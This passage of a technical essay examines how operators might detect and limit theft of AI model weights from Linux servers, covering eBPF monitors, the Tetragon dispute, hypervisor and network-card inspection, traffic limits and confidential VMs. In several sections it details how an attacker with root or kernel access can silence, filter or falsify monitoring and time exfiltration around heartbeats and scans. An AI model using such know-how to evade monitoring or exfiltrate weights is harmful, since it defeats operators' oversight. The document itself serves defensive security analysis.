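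The developers disagree more clearly about whether flaws in the eBPF verifier are a practical threat. An attacker who can load eBPF programs may be able to use such a flaw to enter the kernel. Aqua Security describes these flaws as theoretical and very rare. Tetragon's developers say that past cases show they are possible, and that Tetragon can't stop an attack that succeeds this way. Their view is more realistic, since researchers have demonstrated working attacks on the verifier.

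An attacker may not need root to weaken Tetragon. Tetragon accepts commands through a local socket, a file-like channel that programs use to communicate. Anyone with access to the socket can read the current policies and may be able to change them. By default, only Tetragon's own user and group have access, so other programs on the host should never run under those accounts. If the operator opens a network port for these commands instead, an intruder may be able to send them without any file permissions.

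Many operators manage their hosts with Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a group of machines. Someone who controls its central server can remove Tetragon's policies from every host at once without logging in to any of them. Tetragon's developers suggest requiring more than one person to approve changes to critical policies.

Against an attacker who already has root on the host, they recommend only keeping the component that distributes policies off machines with untrusted workloads. This reduces the damage to the rest of the group but does not protect the host itself. An attacker with root is also the only one missing from their closing table of threats and defences.

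### Protecting a monitor from root

SeaBee, a project from the US National Security Agency, tries to protect eBPF tools from root. Wandke and Satterfield (2025), two of the agency's researchers, presented the approach at a Linux security conference and explained that any privileged process can manipulate the internals of every eBPF tool on the machine.

In an example from the NSA's *Policy Tutorial*, a privileged user made a policy ineffective in KubeArmor, a security tool that uses eBPF to block chosen programs, but KubeArmor kept running and still showed the policy as loaded. The NSA considers this a weakness of almost every eBPF tool. Root can also change the policies of SELinux and AppArmor, two older security modules, but it doesn't have the same access to their internal data, and the system always logs a policy change.

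SeaBee is itself an eBPF tool. It attaches to LSM hooks and refuses operations that would interfere with the tool it protects. The NSA's *SeaBee Capabilities* lists the operations it blocks:

- reading or changing the tool's eBPF data
- sending signals that would stop its processes
- using ptrace on its processes
- deleting eBPF programs that it keeps in a special file system
- loading kernel modules

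The operator signs SeaBee's policies with a private key, which should be stored on another machine so that root on the server can't sign a weaker policy.

Writing the full policy for this protection took hours of experiments, and the NSA warns that the result may still be imperfect. In the tutorial, the first policy stopped the system's own service manager from shutting down KubeArmor. The NSA changed the policy to allow and log shutdown signals, so root can stop KubeArmor again, but doing so leaves a record.

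The NSA's list of unfinished work on SeaBee includes protecting the boot settings, because an administrator could restart the machine without the kernel feature that SeaBee needs. An operator would therefore have to combine SeaBee with Secure Boot.

SeaBee might also protect the model server directly. It blocks ptrace at the access-check hook, which the three standard memory-reading interfaces share, so a policy for the model server could stop root from using any of them. However, SeaBee identifies a protected program by its file path, which for a Python model server is usually the path of the Python interpreter. The policy would then also cover every other Python program on the host, possibly including the thief's. The operator would need to give the server its own copy of the interpreter and test whether the policy blocks all three interfaces.

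### What a missing heartbeat reveals

Tetragon's user-space agent forwards events to a central service. If an attacker kills the agent, Tetragon can no longer report properly, according to *Sending packets directly from BPF* (2026), a summary of a conference talk. If the agent normally sends a heartbeat, the central service can detect when the heartbeat stops.

Suppose the agent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and the central service raises an alarm after 30 seconds of silence. An attacker kills the agent, then immediately starts copying a 140 GB model and sending it out at 10 gigabits per second. When the alarm is raised, 37.5 GB has left. If the alarm automatically cuts the connection, the attacker doesn't get the remaining 102.5 GB, nearly three quarters of the model.

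When a monitor goes silent, an outside observer can't tell an attack from a crash, a network fault or a software update. If 1,000 hosts each restart once a month, they produce about 33 harmless gaps a day, and the operator has to match these to planned maintenance before an automatic response is practical.

A continuing heartbeat doesn't prove that a monitor still works, because a tool can run normally after someone has removed its protection, as the KubeArmor example shows. Testing the whole path is more informative. Another machine can trigger a harmless read of a test process's memory at random times and check that the event arrives. This would reveal a disabled hook, a broken queue or a dead agent, but not interference that affects only events about the attacker.

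Tetragon's developers want it to depend less on its agent. *UDP send kfunc via BPF netpoll* (Liu, Tardy and Wisehart, 2026) proposed letting eBPF programs send network messages directly from the kernel. Tetragon could then keep reporting after its agent died, and send heartbeats when it had no events to report. The messages could also be encrypted. The proposal met resistance and did not go ahead in that form, according to *BPF ksock* (Kourtis and Tardy, 2026), the outline of a conference talk on a replacement design.

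This would help against a user-space root attacker who only kills the agent. A kernel-level attacker could still change the messages before they left.

### The 2022 dispute over Tetragon

The best-known public argument about monitoring from inside the kernel began when Isovalent released Tetragon as open source in May 2022. The launch post originally included a section on stopping attacks through kernel flaws. In the demonstration, a program exploited such a flaw to gain a powerful capability, and Tetragon detected the change and killed the process.

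Wieczorkiewicz and Spengler (2022) replied in *Tetragone* that this was too late. Their employer, grsecurity, sells a hardened version of the Linux kernel. They argued that by the time Tetragon detected the new capability, the exploit could already run code in the kernel and change its memory, so the attacker controlled the system Tetragon relied on to stop the attack.

A monitor needs more privilege than the thing it watches and must be separate from it. Tetragon runs inside the kernel, so it meets both requirements when it watches an ordinary program but neither when it watches the kernel itself.

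To demonstrate the problem, they extended the same exploit to disable Tetragon's policies. This took about two hours, after nearly two days of setting up Tetragon. The policies stayed inactive afterwards, and so did any new ones.

Isovalent's chief technology officer objected that the researchers hadn't published the policy they tested. At their request, he supplied the company's own policy, and the modified exploit defeated that too. After a restart, the company's policy made Tetragon terminate itself. In the researchers' own tests, Tetragon had also stopped legitimate programs such as sudo. A rule broad enough to catch an exploit may therefore be too disruptive for a production server.

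He also asked what the alternative was, since some protection seemed better than none. Wieczorkiewicz and Spengler answered that operators should stop attackers from reaching kernel flaws and make the remaining flaws much harder to exploit. Their company sells this kind of protection, so they had a commercial interest, but their demonstration doesn't depend on the answer.

Isovalent removed the disputed section from its launch post, but the post still promotes Tetragon's ability to block operations as they happen (Isovalent, 2022). Most of that claim holds despite the criticism. Wieczorkiewicz and Spengler themselves accept that Tetragon can keep user-space programs from using kernel features they don't need, which may stop an attacker from reaching a known flaw. On a model server, Tetragon can still block root from reading memory, as long as the attacker hasn't disabled Tetragon or entered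 the kernel.

### Is weak protection better than none?

Three months later, *Return to sender* (Fournier, 2022) presented KRIe, an eBPF tool for detecting attacks on the kernel. Fournier, a security engineer at Datadog, agreed that detecting an attacker after a compromise is "fighting a lost battle" and called his tool a last resort. He still thought it was useful against unskilled attackers and ready-made rootkits, and that it could sometimes detect an attack early enough to block it.

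How much KRIe slows a system depends on how much it checks. Compiling the Linux kernel took 5 minutes 53 seconds without KRIe and 8 minutes 16 seconds with all its features, an increase of 40 percent. With one check that runs on every system call turned off, the increase was 1 percent.

Linux Kernel Runtime Guard (LKRG) takes a similar approach with a kernel module that looks for unauthorised changes to the running kernel and to process identities. Openwall, the project behind its first releases, describes LKRG as "bypassable by design" but says that bypassing it tends to require more complicated or less reliable exploits.

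CIQ's *LKRG 1.0* cites a 2020 master's thesis by Juho Junnila in which LKRG detected 8 of 9 kernel rootkits when it was loaded before them. CIQ, which promotes LKRG, adds that the ninth wasn't strictly a rootkit. This is some evidence that LKRG works against existing malware, but the sample is small, and the result doesn't show how LKRG would do against an attacker who had prepared for it.

A simple calculation shows what such a tool can contribute. Let *C* mean that an attacker controls the kernel and *N* that the tool reports nothing unusual. Bayes' rule gives

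odds of *C* after a normal report = odds of *C* before × P(*N* | *C*) / P(*N* | not *C*)

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker controls a host, or odds of 1 to 99, and that a healthy host always produces a normal report. If the attacker uses a common rootkit that the tool misses one time in nine, a normal report lowers the odds to 1 to 891, or a chance of about 0.1 percent. If the attacker can always make the report look normal, the odds stay at 1 to 99.

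The sceptic is therefore right about well-prepared attackers, but the claim is too strong if it covers all attackers. An attacker who plans to steal a valuable model is more likely than most to prepare. Wieczorkiewicz and Spengler add that once a method of silencing a popular tool exists, others can include it in their exploits with little effort. A tool's record against old rootkits may therefore overstate its performance against new attacks.

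### Silencing, filtering and falsifying

A kernel-level attacker can interfere with monitoring in several ways, and some are much harder to notice than others.

| Interference | Consequence | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing | The tool stops producing or sending events | A missing heartbeat or a failed test read |
| Filtering | Events about the attacker disappear, but others continue | An independent record of the same activity |
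| Falsifying | The tool reports events that didn't happen, or wrong details of real ones | A conflict with records from outside the host |

Filtering is particularly suited to hiding a memory theft. An attacker who copies the model through /proc/pid/mem passes the access check only once, so removing one event may be enough. The log would still contain logins, program starts and successful test reads.

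Signatures on monitoring programs don't solve this, because the kernel checks them only when it loads the programs. Fuhriman (2026), in *MITRE's New Framework*, argues that operators also need to check continuously whether the running programs still match what they approved. He reports that in one case from his company's security tests, an eBPF program had silently stopped logging system calls, so the malicious activity went unnoticed.

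In July 2026 the research organisation MITRE published a draft framework for this kind of checking. It divides the evidence into evidence about the hardware, the software a machine loads, and the state of the running system. Fuhriman's employer, Invary, helped develop the framework and sells a product that checks the running system. Fuhriman says the product doesn't rely on signals that an attacker can suppress. That claim depends on where the checker runs, because a checker that relies on the kernel it checks is as exposed to an attacker in the kernel as any other sensor.

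### How hard it is to enter the kernel

The sceptical argument matters less if few attackers can gain kernel-level access. Module signatures, lockdown and similar controls can remove the easy routes from root to the kernel, leaving attackers to exploit flaws in the kernel's own code.

Copy Fail, one such flaw, went unnoticed in Linux from 2017 until Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found it with an AI tool for analysing source code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher*. The security company Bugcrowd reports that the tool took about an hour and needed a single prompt.

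The defenders' side took much longer, as the dates in Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* show:

- 23 March: Lee reported the flaw to the kernel's security team.
- 1 April: The fix entered the main kernel source.
- 29 April: The flaw became public.

The kernel developers had a fix after nine days. At least four weeks later, when Tenable wrote its summary, some major Linux distributions still hadn't released it. Once a distribution releases the fix, an operator still has to install it and restart every server. A four-week restart cycle adds another two weeks on average.

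Copy Fail lets an ordinary local user become root, as the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* explains. Although the flaw is in the kernel, an attacker can use it this way without running their own code there. Tetragon's or Tracee's hooks would still be active when the attacker gained root. If SeaBee or a similar tool protected the monitor, the attacker might need a second flaw to disable it without leaving a record.

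A second flaw may not be hard to find. In a 2026 oss-sec mailing list discussion of another kernel flaw, one contributor expected more variants in the same module as long as its underlying design remained, and recommended keeping the temporary protection in place even after the fixes.

AI tools also help defenders find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Copy Fail is an example, since Lee reported it privately. But a fix protects a server only after the operator installs it, and an attacker can study the published fix in the meantime. Borkmann and Fastabend present Shirudo as a way to protect servers during that wait.

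An operator protecting valuable weights should therefore assume that a capable attacker with root may also reach the kernel. An attacker must run a program on the machine to exploit Copy Fail and similar flaws, so keeping other people's code off the model server makes them harder to exploit. Bugcrowd lists sandboxes that run AI-written code among the systems most at risk. Any code a model runs as part of its work should run on a separate machine, or at least in a virtual machine with its own kernel.

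### Watching from the hypervisor

If the model server runs in a virtual machine, the hypervisor can inspect its memory from outside. Neither root nor kernel code in the virtual machine can directly control the hypervisor. To interfere with the inspection itself, an attacker would need a flaw in the hypervisor or access to its management system.

Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection works this way on Google's cloud. Google says it needs no software inside the virtual machine and looks for cryptocurrency miners, known malware and signs of kernel rootkits, including unexpected changes to the kernel's code or its system call table. It might therefore detect an attacker who alters either of these to filter the monitor's events.

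The service detects the effects of an attack but not a memory read, because reading the weights doesn't change them. A later scan might find a thief's unusual program or a changed kernel, but only if they are still there. Google has said that the service scans memory every 30 minutes. If copying 140 GB within the machine takes 14 seconds and the thief then removes every trace, there is less than a 1 percent chance that a brief scan falls within those 14 seconds.

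The hypervisor reads memory as raw bytes, so it also needs detailed information about the kernel's data structures to turn those bytes into a list of processes or modules. It can reliably compare the kernel's code with an approved copy because the code should rarely change. The list of processes is harder to check because it changes constantly, and an attacker in the kernel can alter it to mislead the hypervisor.

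In principle, a hypervisor could detect the read itself. It could mark the memory that holds the weights so that the processor interrupts the virtual machine at each access and hands control to the hypervisor. Weights of 140 GB fill about 34 million ordinary 4 KiB pages. If each page caused a one-microsecond interruption, each pass over them would take about 34 seconds longer, which is far too slow for a server that computes with the weights in host memory.

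It would be more practical for a copy of the weights that stays in host memory after the server has loaded them onto a GPU. The server rarely touches that copy, so any access would be suspicious. But deleting the copy is simpler and safer, and neither measure covers the weights in GPU memory.

### Making the hypervisor protect the kernel

A hypervisor can also prevent some changes to the kernel. For each virtual machine, the processor keeps a second set of memory permissions that only the hypervisor can change. The hypervisor can use them to make the kernel's code read-only and stop the processor from running new kernel code without approval. Windows has such a feature, and Microsoft engineers proposed one for Linux in 2023 called Heki ("hypervisor-enforced kernel integrity").

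This limits what a kernel-level attacker can change. For example, an attacker who exploits a flaw could no longer overwrite the code of the access check. They could still misuse the kernel's existing code or alter data that must stay writable, such as the queue of events waiting to leave the host.

Monitoring tools make it harder for a hypervisor to protect kernel code. The kernel compiles eBPF programs into machine code at runtime, and placing a kprobe modifies existing kernel code. The hypervisor has to allow these changes for Tetragon while blocking similar ones by an attacker. One solution is to load every monitoring program early and then lock the kernel's code, but the operator then can't add hooks later without a restart.

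Kernel integrity protection makes a sensor inside the kernel more likely to keep reporting memory reads, though it doesn't detect those reads itself. It also blocks some attacks, and an alert about a blocked change is good evidence that someone is attacking the kernel.

### Inspecting memory from a network card

Many AI servers don't use virtual machines, because operators want direct access to the GPUs. These servers can have a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. The card can read the server's memory through direct memory access.

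NVIDIA's DOCA Argus runs on BlueField cards, which are separate from the host, so an attacker in the host's kernel can't simply switch it off as they could a Tetragon agent. NVIDIA says that Argus inspects running AI workloads in real time without software installed on the host, and that an attacker on the host can't see it working.

Like the hypervisor's inspection, this mainly detects effects. The card can look for an unknown program, a changed process or a suspicious module, but reading the model server's memory leaves no trace in that memory. More frequent inspections are more likely to catch a short-lived program, but they still don't show which memory it read.

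The card's independence is also limited. The host's kernel normally controls the IOMMU, so a kernel-level attacker may be able to cut off the card's access to memory. The card should therefore raise an alarm when it can no longer read the expected data. It also has to interpret kernel data that the attacker may have falsified.

An inspection card also adds a new way to steal the weights, because anyone who takes control of it may be able to read the server's memory without passing any of Linux's checks. A hypervisor with an inspection service creates the same risk. The operator therefore has to protect these systems at least as well as the model server, with separate administrators if possible. The card adds little protection against someone who both manages it and has root on the server.

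### Limiting what leaves

A device outside the server can also restrict outgoing traffic without inspecting memory. It might be a separate firewall, or a network card that the host can't reconfigure. A firewall inside the server's kernel isn't enough, because a kernel-level attacker controls it.

If a server normally sends about 2 MB of answers a second and an outside device limits it to 4 MB a second, a thief who leaves normal service running has about 2 MB a second left for stolen data. Sending 140 GB would then take about 19 hours, compared with almost two minutes over an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection. The thief could use the whole 4 MB and finish in under 10 hours, but users would notice that the server had stopped answering.

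Reducing the weights from 16 bits to 4 bits each would cut these times to about five hours and two and a half hours, which would still give the operator time to respond. A host under attack might send no useful events during that period, but the outside device would detect that the host's traffic had doubled.

A traffic limit detects only the effect of a theft and can't distinguish weights from other data. It also does little to protect small secrets, since 200 MB of users' prompts can leave in less than two minutes at 2 MB a second. The limit has to cover every way out of the server, including its storage and management networks.

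### The conflict with confidential virtual machines

A confidential virtual machine protects its memory from the hypervisor. With technologies such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the processor encrypts the memory using keys that the hypervisor can't access. A cloud administrator who reads the memory from outside the virtual machine gets only encrypted data.

The same encryption prevents a hypervisor from scanning the virtual machine's memory for attackers, which is why Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection doesn't support confidential virtual machines. Similarly, a network card can normally read only the parts of memory that the virtual machine shares.

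Memory encryption doesn't help against an attacker inside the virtual machine, because the processor decrypts the memory for software running there. Root can still use the standard interfaces, and a malicious kernel module can still read everything. An operator who adopts confidential computing may therefore block attackers outside the virtual machine but lose the best way to observe attackers inside it.

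The choice depends on whom the operator trusts. A company that rents servers may worry most about the provider's staff and accept the loss of outside inspection. A company that owns its servers and has a separate hypervisor team may prefer to let that team inspect the servers, although this adds another group of people who could steal the weights.

AMD's SEV-SNP can divide a confidential virtual machine into privilege levels. A small monitor at the most privileged level could inspect and protect the Linux kernel at a lower one, while memory encryption prevents the cloud provider from reading the machine's memory. The owner of the weights could use remote attestation to check that the approved monitor was running before sending it the key that decrypts them. The monitor would still have to interpret the kernel's data, and its code would need to be small enough to check thoroughly.

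Limits on outgoing traffic work in either case because they don't require access to memory. A cloud provider's administrator may control those limits, but sees only encrypted weights on a confidential virtual machine. To steal a usable copy, the administrator would normally need help from someone inside the virtual machine or a flaw in the encryption technology.
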